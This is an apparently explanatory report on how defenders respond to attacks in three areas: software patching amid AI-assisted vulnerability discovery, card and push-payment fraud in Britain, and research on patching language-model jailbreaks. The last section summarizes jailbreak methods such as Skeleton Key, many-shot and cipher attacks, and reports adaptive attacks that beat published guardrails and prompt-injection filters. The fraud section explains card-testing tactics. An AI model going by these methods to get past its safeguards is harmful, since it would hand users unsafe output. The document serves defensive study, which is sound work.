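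The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, thinks the backlog grew because the work increased faster than anyone could do it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each listed flaw on each machine separately, and the total rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over a four-year period. The median time from detecting one to closing it stayed at nine days, and organizations closed more than ever. But 35 percent were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and about 9 percent seem likely to stay open indefinitely. The surge in AI-assisted discovery does not explain the backlog, because the data end in October 2025, before the surge began (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

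The nine-day and 43-day figures are compatible if, as seems likely, the longer one measures the time until an organization has dealt with its last affected machine. Defenders patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30 percent more than the year before, but these early patches fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent of all cases. Some of the growth in cases may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, and Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends, but the pattern is still informative. Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light," a limit on how fast any process can go when it depends on people to sort flaws, approve changes and wait for a maintenance window.

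CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, such as when attackers are already exploiting it or can automate the attack. A customer who patched the BeyondTrust flaw within three days would have been just ahead of the first attackers Google saw, while one who took 43 days would have been exposed for more than five weeks.

### The flood of fixes in 2026

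By mid-November 2026, the organizations that assign ID numbers to software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, more than twice the total for 2025. In late September, experts had expected 96,000 for the whole year. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the recorded flaws with the help of AI.

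The share of published flaws that attackers exploit fell from 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count. The number of exploited flaws can still rise if the total grows enough. Taken at face value, a 1.4 percent share of 100,000 published flaws would be 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck identified in 2025. But the ratio is a poor guide, because many flaws that attackers start to use in one year were published in an earlier one. The number of published flaws also grew partly because more organizations gained the right to issue CVE numbers, which is why Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate the ratio.

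VulnCheck counted 10 percent more newly exploited flaws in its latest half-year than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45 percent. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited AI with finding, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. So far, flaws found by AI seem no more likely to be exploited than others, but evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw is published, so attacks on the newest flaws may not have been counted yet.

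Microsoft shows how quickly a vendor can speed up its patching. It fixed 974 flaws in September 2026, up from about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*). It fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and another 1,093 in November. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Companies often test each update before installing it to make sure it won't break their other software, and security experts warn that the volume is straining the people who do this testing (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

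Very few of these flaws needed urgent attention. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's list of exploited flaws. A company that installed those 26 patches first would have closed the Microsoft holes known to be in use. But a flaw joins the list only after someone has been attacked, and the list misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against the real vulnerable machines it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed 12 of those flaws.

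Open-source maintainers face the same surge in vulnerability reports with fewer people to handle them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. At the beginning of September, the ledger showed 202 flaws fixed and 2,096 reported to maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Two months later, it showed 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Over those two months, maintainers received well over a hundred new reports for each additional fix.

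Some of the reports were wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Checking a bad report takes time that could go into fixing a real flaw. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closing of bug-reporting programs, including curl's, to backlogs of reports.

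VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which makes the project look worse than it should. Anthropic had disclosed only about a fifth of those findings, and maintainers can't fix what hasn't been reported to them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Large vendors with paid staff may be fixing what they find much faster than the ledger suggests.

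The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported that autumn were faster but not novel, which fits Google's description of attackers targeting disclosed flaws.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

All this searching makes sense only if it leaves software safer. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned that in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about it and go after everyone who is slow to install. If the researcher had left the flaw alone, attackers might never have found it. In simplified form, finding and publishing a flaw reduces harm only if:

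chance that attackers would have found it × harm from a secret attack > harm to customers who patch late

Suppose a secret attack would cost victims $1 million and publishing the flaw would cost late patchers $100,000. Publishing is then worthwhile if attackers have more than a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves. Rescorla thought this chance was low when a program contains a great many flaws, because two people searching separately would rarely find the same one. He examined records of reported flaws in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the supply of flaws was shrinking, even though he chose most of his assumptions to favor finding it.

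Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. Of the reported flaws, 62 percent were already present when the study began, and reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for an old flaw.

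The two results are compatible, because searching can use up the flaws in code that nobody changes while programmers add new ones elsewhere, so the total stays about the same. OpenBSD is also a favorable case, since its developers had been looking for flaws systematically for years. A program with more flaws to begin with, or less careful programmers, might show no decline over the same period.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei and colleagues found that in about three out of five of the software releases they examined, the first flaw took longer to appear after release than the second did after the first. If people simply found the easiest flaws first, these gaps should get longer, not shorter. The researchers called the quiet period after release a honeymoon and attributed it to attackers needing time to learn how a new program works. Code carried over from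 older versions shortened the honeymoon, because attackers already knew it.

This gives defenders a reason to release new versions often, and frequent changes to a malware detector might set attackers back in much the same way. It also gives defenders a reason to worry about AI, because a model that can read an unfamiliar program in an afternoon removes most of the delay that the honeymoon depended on.

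### What AI-assisted discovery changes

AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so a flaw that defenders leave alone is more likely to be used in an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe use their model to make the same point about automated tools. VulnCheck's count of 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings hints at such overlap, though it's unclear how many repeat an outside researcher's discovery. In the example above, raising the chance of rediscovery from 5 to 30 percent would turn publication from a mistake into a clear benefit.

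However, faster exploits and slower patch installation increase the harm to customers who patch late. If that harm grew from $100,000 to $400,000, the same 30 percent chance would no longer justify publication. Whether Rescorla's conclusion holds therefore depends on how quickly customers install patches, the step AI has so far helped least.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that attackers would probably gain more from AI in the short term and that defenders could gain more later with a coordinated effort. It based this partly on how little defenders had used AI to sort and fix flaws. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, but that is no longer true. Microsoft's output suggests that large vendors have since caught up on fixing flaws, but their customers still lag in installing the patches. Lohn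 and Jackson's 2022 models had pointed to the same bottleneck.

Models' ability to write correct patches is less certain than the volume of patches suggests. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws, using single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback from a checking program, and free exploration of the code. Both models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Often they closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine ones, and both companies have released stronger models since. But a partial patch is worse than a late one in one respect, because it leads attackers to the right part of the program while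 customers who installed it believe they are safe.

The long-run case for defenders is that a vendor can search its own code with a good model and remove flaws before anyone installs the program. That leaves no patch for attackers to study or for customers to install late. Vendors also have the source code, and programs like Glasswing let them use the strongest models before attackers can. Although VulnCheck has criticized Anthropic, it expects that giving defenders access to such models will help them strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first. If new code has few flaws and the old ones gradually run out, attackers will find less and less even if they search faster.

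Nobody can yet tell from the counts whether the supply of vulnerabilities has started to run out. A record month is consistent with either a dwindling supply or a practically endless one, and the drop in Microsoft's fixes from October to November covers too short a period to mean anything. A better sign would be a falling rate of discovery in old, unchanged code despite heavier searching, which is what Ozment and Schechter measured. Depletion could stall if AI tools lead programmers to write much more code without making it more secure.

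The long-run benefits of faster patching will reach different machines at different times. A browser that updates itself overnight can benefit almost at once. A router that its owner never updates gets no protection from a new patch, and the patch alerts more attackers to its flaw. The same will be true of Windows 10 after October 2027, when Microsoft plans to end free security updates for it. Windows 11 shares much of its code, so each Windows 11 patch may reveal a flaw that remains unpatched in Windows 10.

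## Payment fraud

A bank runs its fraud checks on its own servers, so a new check protects every customer as soon as the bank deploys it. Learning which payments were fraudulent takes longer. A thief who uses a stolen card knows within seconds whether the payment went through, but the bank may not find out that it was theft until the cardholder reads a statement weeks later and complains.

### How a bank checks a card payment

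Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modeled on the one their industrial partner used. It has five layers:

1. **Basic checks.** The shop's terminal or website asks the card issuer's server whether the card is active, whether the account has enough money and how many attempts there have been. For online payments, the answer has to come within a few milliseconds.
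2. **Blocking rules.** Simple if-then rules refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent, using only the information in the request.
3. **Scoring rules.** Once the payment is approved, the system adds information about the cardholder's habits, and more rules give the payment a fraud score. A rule might give 0.95 out of 1 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent.
4. **A classifier.** It estimates the probability of fraud from all of this information together.
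5. **Investigators.** They call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments, record which payments were genuine, and immediately block any card that a thief has used.

The classifier in this system runs after approval, so it can help prevent later thefts but can't stop the first one. A bank that runs its classifier before approval can stop the first theft too, but has to decide without calling anyone.

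Investigators label payments for the classifier the same day, but for very few cards. The other labels depend on cardholders, who may take weeks to dispute a payment. If nobody disputes a payment within, for example, a month, the system treats it as genuine, so a theft that the cardholder overlooks is labeled genuine. Retraining the classifier more often doesn't make the cardholder-dependent labels arrive sooner.

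### Learning from late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways around the delay on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent. They replayed the payments day by day, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late.

Their method trains one classifier only on the investigators' answers and another only on the late labels, then averages the two probabilities. If a single classifier learned from both, the few recent answers would have little influence among the many older labels. The table shows the results for 2014–15.

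| What the classifier learned from | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Investigators' answers and late labels, in separate classifiers | 37 |
| Investigators' answers only | 32 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 30 |
| Investigators' answers and late labels, in one classifier | 25 |
| Late labels only | 25 |

Compared with using late labels alone, the classifier would have found five more fraudulent cards per 100 without the one-week delay, and it found 12 more when it used the investigators' answers well. Those answers are especially useful because they concern suspicious payments, the ones the classifier has to tell apart.

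In another test, labels arrived 15 days late. A classifier retrained every day on these labels found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 in the 2014–15 data, and one that was never retrained found 23. In the 2013 data, the figures were 24 and 20. Daily retraining achieved little without recent labels. The real problem is probably harder than this test, because the thieves in recorded data can't react to a new classifier.

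Investigators check only payments that the system already suspects, so their answers don't quickly label new kinds of fraud that look normal. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard statistical correction that gives less weight to the kinds of payment investigators check most often. This lowered the result for investigators' answers alone from 32 to 26, because it reduced the influence of the most useful examples.

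Another remedy is to have investigators check some payments that don't look suspicious, but each such check replaces one more likely to find fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests for these checks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) kept the two-classifier design and compared strategies for choosing which payments to check.

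A bank may also never learn whether a payment it refused was genuine, so as it automates more refusals, it needs another source of fresh labels. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework for deciding when to automate, based on fresh audit evidence and reviewers' workload. The paper uses no proprietary customer data, so the framework's benefit to a real bank remains uncertain.

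### Testing stolen cards

In card testing, a thief with a list of stolen card numbers makes a small online payment with each one to find out which still work. If a thief buys 10,000 numbers for $2 each and 2,000 of them work, each working card has cost $10. The banks learn much less from these payments than the thief does, because many cardholders won't notice or dispute such a small charge.

Limiting the number of attempts per card doesn't help, since the thief tries each card only once. A shop could instead limit each device to 10 different cards an hour. The thief would need 1,000 hours to try 10,000 cards at one shop, but only one hour at 1,000 shops. Each shop would see just 10 attempts, while a company that processes payments for all of them could see all 10,000 and block the device everywhere. The thief would then have to keep finding new devices, or ways to disguise the old one, which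 raises the rebuild cost.

A limit on attempts per card is much more useful when the thief has to guess the card's details. Suppose the thief knows the card number but not the expiration date, which could be any of 60 months, or the three-digit security code, which leaves 60,000 combinations. The thief may need to try all of them if the refusal message is only "declined," but needs at most 1,060 attempts if the message shows which detail is wrong, because the thief can then find the date first and the code second.

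Sharing data matters here too. If the card issuer allows 10 wrong attempts in total, a thief who already knows the date has a 1 percent chance of guessing the code. But if each shop keeps its own count, the thief can try all 1,000 codes by making 10 attempts at each of 100 shops. Both defenses also cause trouble for honest customers. Someone who mistyped the date doesn't learn what to correct, and a cardholder can be locked out because a stranger was guessing their code.

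A bank has to tell the shop whether it will be paid, so it can't hide a refusal the way Facebook hid blocked messages from phishers. But it can approve the test payment and block the card soon afterward. If banks block half of the 2,000 working cards before the thief can use or sell them, the cost of each usable card doubles to $20. Blocking a card the next day is too late, however, if automation lets the thief spend the money within minutes of the test.

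UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows how online card fraud has changed in Britain, using figures from the trade association's member banks. The figures cover all fraud committed remotely with stolen card details, most of it online. They leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how much card testing takes place.

| Remote card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a loss | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
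| Total losses | £432 million | £424 million |
| Average loss per case | £300 | £132 |

Thieves took slightly less money in 2025 than in 2016, but they needed more than twice as many cards. UK Finance credits extra identity checks, such as one-time passcodes, with reducing the average loss. Criminals now trick people into revealing the codes, sometimes to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Card spending has grown a lot, and losses on all types of card fraud fell from 8.4 to 5.7 pence per £100 spent. That is an improvement for the payment system, though more cardholders have to deal with a theft.

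The association also shares data between banks. In 2025, its intelligence unit recovered nearly 2.8 million stolen card numbers and passed them to the issuers, who could act before thieves used the cards. Sharing such a list helps even before anyone has disputed a payment.

### Transfers that victims make themselves

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim may believe the money is for a builder, an investment or a romantic partner. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the real customer is making the payment.

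Most of these transfers in Britain go through Faster Payments, which moves money almost instantly. The criminal can then send the money on through mule accounts, which belong to people who move stolen money for others. By the time a victim complains, most of it can no longer be recovered. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the sending banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for reimbursement.

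One answer is to slow down suspicious payments. Since October 30, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have been able to hold an outgoing transfer for up to four business days. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but isn't enough by itself to justify a hold. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It can hold the payment only as long as it needs to investigate, and must cover any interest or late fees that the delay causes.

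These limits are necessary because nearly all transfers are honest. Frontier Economics found that scams made up about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments after October 2024. A bank that held 1 percent of all the money and caught half of the scam money would hold £10,000 of every £1 million sent, of which only £58 would be going to criminals.

A hold gives the bank time to call the customer and the customer time to check the story. Someone about to pay a fake invoice from a builder, for example, can call the real builder. Refusing the payment may be less effective, because a victim who still trusts the criminal can go to another bank. Some banks have specialist staff who talk to customers and try to convince them that they are being deceived.

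Four days may not be enough for an investment scam, because the victim can believe in the investment for much longer. Frontier Economics cites 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, in which victims took about 18 months on average to report the scam. Refundee's clients may not be typical, but the delay is far longer than any hold. Many victims never provide a label. In a January 2025 survey for the PSR, only half of APP scam victims had tried to get their money back.

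### Making banks pay for scams

On October 7, 2024, shortly before the new power to hold payments took effect, the PSR began requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts, and firms can reject a claim if the customer was not careful enough. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Britain was still the only country to require this.

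Reimbursement gives firms a reason to stop scams, though it doesn't take any money back from the criminal. This is particularly true of receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before, even when their own customers' accounts received the stolen money. In the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to PSR (2026). They rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had been careless.

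Total losses from APP fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025, the first full year of the rules, according to UK Finance. The last row of the table gives the total without investment scams.

| Losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized fraud, including stolen cards | £709 million | £744 million | £703 million |
| All APP fraud | £460 million | £484 million | £576 million |
| Investment scams | £108 million | £158 million | £222 million |
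| Other APP fraud | £352 million | £326 million | £355 million |

Investment scams accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase in APP fraud in 2025. Romance scams, advance-fee scams and sales of goods that never arrive also reached record levels. But losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell from £137 million in 2021 to £56 million in 2025. Banks can warn customers about impostors and check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer entered. These defenses do little when the victim intends to pay the account holder and doesn't know the investment is fake. Criminals may have moved toward scams that banks find harder to stop, although UK Finance's data can't show whether the same groups changed their methods.

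### Why the fraud figures disagree

Frontier Economics reported a much more favorable result than UK Finance did. It found that losses from scams over Faster Payments were 21 percent lower in the year after the reimbursement rule began than in April to December 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from the label delay. Frontier Economics counts a scam on the day the victim sent the money, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. UK Finance's 2025 figures therefore include many investment scams that began before the rules took effect. UK Finance also includes international payments and more businesses. When Frontier Economics counted its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

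Counting by the date of the scam also has a drawback, because victims hadn't yet reported many of the most recent ones. To make periods comparable, Frontier Economics included only losses reported within six months of the scam, which had covered 80 percent of the reported value in 2023. UK Finance (2026) objected in its July response that this misses much romance and investment fraud, which is growing.

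The missing fifth of losses, those reported after more than six months, could change the result. If losses reported within six months fell by 21 percent, later-reported losses would have to rise by about 84 percent to cancel the reduction. That is possible, since UK Finance's figure for investment scams rose by 105 percent between 2023 and 2025, though some of those scams began before the rules. Frontier Economics also considers the opposite assumption, that later-reported losses fell as much as the others, which would increase the total reduction to £91 million a year. More victims will have to report their losses before anyone can tell which assumption is closer.

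Even if fraud did fall, the rules may not have caused the drop. They applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23 percent. This pattern would be expected if the new liability mattered most to the firms with the most fraud. But unusually high rates also tend to fall back toward the average on their own, and firms with weak controls had more room to improve.

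Interviews suggest that the rules played a part. One firm said that reimbursement was the main reason it had invested in new detection models, payment holds and better warnings, and that its losses were about half of what it had forecast. Firms introduced several defenses together, so it is hard to tell how much the holds contributed.

Some of the fraud may also have moved to other types of payment. Frontier Economics estimates that losses from personal accounts to international scams, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

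This displacement could cancel most of the benefit. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit of the rules at £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting what firms spent on prevention and handling claims. If slower scams fell as much as the others and the rules caused the whole increase in international scams, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics considers a gain more likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the PSR planned to begin a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, partly because some victims still don't get their money back.

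## Laboratory tests of jailbreak patching

A chatbot's developer can often learn that a jailbreak worked much sooner than a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent, which may take weeks, because the model's answer shows it. The same trick can be worded in many ways, so blocking one message achieves little. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers wait for a new jailbreak to appear, generate many variants of it and train the defense on all of them. They saw this as an alternative to searching for a perfect defense, since outsiders had broken some of the best published defenses within hours of release.

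### Six attacks and five defenses

Peng and colleagues tested the idea with RapidResponseBench, a benchmark they built from six published jailbreak strategies. They gave the defense examples of each strategy's original version but none of its altered version.

| Strategy | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works | Also misspells or translates words |
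| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in another task, such as completing a program | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

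The researchers attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama Guard 2, a guardrail from Meta, checked each user message before the model answered. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked. The examples, the tests of the original strategies and the tests of the altered ones each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a defense couldn't do well by memorizing requests.

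The simplest of the five defenses has a language model write text patterns that match known jailbreaks, and blocks any message that fits one. A second turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a small classifier on those numbers. A third leaves the guardrail unchanged but gives it the five known jailbreaks most similar to each message it checks. A fourth adds a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's message. The fifth, which worked best, fine-tunes the guardrail.

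### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

All five defenses use proliferation, the researchers' name for generating variants of an observed jailbreak. With fine-tuning, the whole update works like this:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak by checking the model's answers after users have received them.
2. A second language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes a new jailbreak that uses it to ask for something else.
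3. The model repeats this for up to 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread over many harmful requests.
4. The developer mixes these jailbreaks, 5,000 to 6,000 in all, with an equal number of ordinary messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
5. The developer fine-tunes the guardrail on the mixture, so that it learns to tell the two kinds of message apart.
6. The developer resets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses the same share of messages as before.

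Some of the variants do not contain the intended harmful request. In one case, the second model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb instructions, but it wrote a request for a household device that could warn neighbors of an emergency. If such a message stays in the training set, the guardrail learns to block a harmless request.

### What one example achieved

After fine-tuning on one example of each strategy, the guardrail cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 240 on the original strategies and about 16 on the altered ones. The text patterns cut it by a factor of more than 15 on the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the guardrail did, a weakness they share with antivirus signatures.

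Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks on the fine-tuned guardrail succeeded 12 percent of the time, averaged over original and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. The training sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40 percent, and some steps up brought no improvement.

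This lets defenders learn while suffering far fewer real attacks. The guarantee that Barth and colleagues proved for reactive defenders can require thousands of real attacks, whereas here generated variants replaced almost all of them.

All five defenses made the system refuse more of the harmless WildChat messages. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, and the increase from fine-tuning was minimal. But the fine-tuned guardrail had trained on messages from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped it. The collection's creators had also filtered out inappropriate messages, so the test probably contains few borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. People who ask such questions may see a larger increase in refusals.

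### What the benchmark leaves out

RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defense needs, but not how many hours an update takes. It assumes the developer notices the first successful jailbreak, though noticing it may be the slowest part of the response. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which works best if most people who discover them mean no harm. It would also help if attackers first tried a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, because the developer could then patch it before anyone used it for something worse. The researchers warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm.

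The main limitation is that Peng and colleagues fixed the altered attacks in advance, so none were designed to exploit what the updated guardrail had learned or failed to learn. A real attacker would see a refusal and try something else. Even an attacker who learns nothing from refusals can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1.3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 48 percent. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design new strategies around them.

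### Attackers who adapt to a fixed defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did roughly the opposite, leaving the defenses unchanged and letting the attackers adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The table gives some of the results.

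| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt that keep the model on the user's task | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
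| MELON | A second run of the model that exposes injected instructions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Ready-made attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

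These results are discouraging for jailbreak patching because the best defense in RapidResponseBench is also a filter trained on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones. Many of the messages that got past the filters did not look harmful out of context, so a filter could catch them only by blocking many more legitimate messages. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Three of the four filters are built in much the same way and trained on similar data, so they probably share weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

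However, the test conditions favored the attackers. They had a large computing budget because the researchers wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. In the tests of filters, the automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which a company can keep secret. Most importantly, no defender responded to the attacks. A defense that takes an attacker a week to break may be worthwhile if the developer can replace it in an hour, but the tests didn't measure either time.

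Peng and colleagues tested a case where only the defender speeds up, while Nasr and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to a fixed defense. Testing the full response loop requires a defense that keeps changing while attackers adapt to it.

### A guardrail that learns from what it misses

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense with two checks. The first compares each incoming message with known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods, and the second inspects the model's answer. When an attack gets past the first check but not the second, the system adds the message to its collection of known jailbreaks. The researchers tested this feedback on its own, starting without any stored knowledge. The first check detected 3.3 percent of jailbreaks on average at the start and 80 percent after about 90 attacks.

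GuardrailAgent learned fastest when attackers reused a template. For several such attacks, detection reached nearly 100 percent after a few examples. It did much worse against PAIR and the similar method TAP, which produce more varied messages. Peng and colleagues generated variants to handle this variety, while GuardrailAgent's feedback stores only the message it missed.

The system also can't learn from an attack that neither check detects. In a test limited to jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the second check caught only 16 percent of those that got past the first, so the system could not have learned from the other 84 percent.

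With its full collection, GuardrailAgent detected about 94 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of 1,000 harmless requests. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's guardrail, detected about 72 percent of jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless requests. One of GuardrailAgent's false positives was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It resembled a travel-planning prompt from a public collection of jailbreaks, although that prompt appears harmless too.

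In their main tests of GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues used ready-made attacks on three older models with weak safeguards. Some of these attacks had been adapted to the model behind the guardrail, but none to GuardrailAgent itself.

A smaller test did include adaptation, using a program that reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to try to make each one less similar to the known ones. After rewording, only 1.4 percent got past the first check and drew a harmful answer, compared with 4.9 percent before, so the rewording may have weakened the attacks. But the program stopped rewording a jailbreak as soon as it evaded one part of the first check. An attacker who kept revising until the model gave a harmful answer would be a harder test.

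### A defense and an attacker that both adapt

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a full response loop. Its defense, SED, protects AI agents without retraining any model. After each task, a language model classifies the agent's recorded actions as harmful or not. If they were harmful, SED writes a rule that describes what to look for and how to respond, and groups it with related rules. Before the next task, SED selects up to three relevant rules, along with any broader rules that cover them, and adds them to the agent's instructions. A rule written after one attack can therefore protect the agent on the next task.

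The researchers tested SED against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two automated attackers that revise their prompts based on the agent's answers. Both sides therefore kept adapting, although the attackers had a fixed number of attempts for each harmful request. The table shows attack success rates for agents built on three models.

| Model | Attacker | No defense | Best of four other defenses | SED |
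|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 80% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28% | 14% | 11% |

SED did best in all six comparisons, but in three of them it was less than four percentage points ahead of the best alternative. Attackers still benefited from adapting. When Le and colleagues used ready-made jailbreaks for the same set of harmful requests, only 3 percent succeeded against SED on the DeepSeek model.

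SED also increased the number of attempts needed for a successful attack. In a run of 100 harmful requests on the DeepSeek model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defense and on 10 against SED. Its successes took about 11 attempts on average against SED, compared with 4 without a defense. If it used a full budget of 50 attempts on every request where it failed, it needed about 460 attempts per success against SED and 5 against the undefended agent, a roughly 90-fold increase. An automated attacker may still be able to make that many attempts if each one takes few resources.

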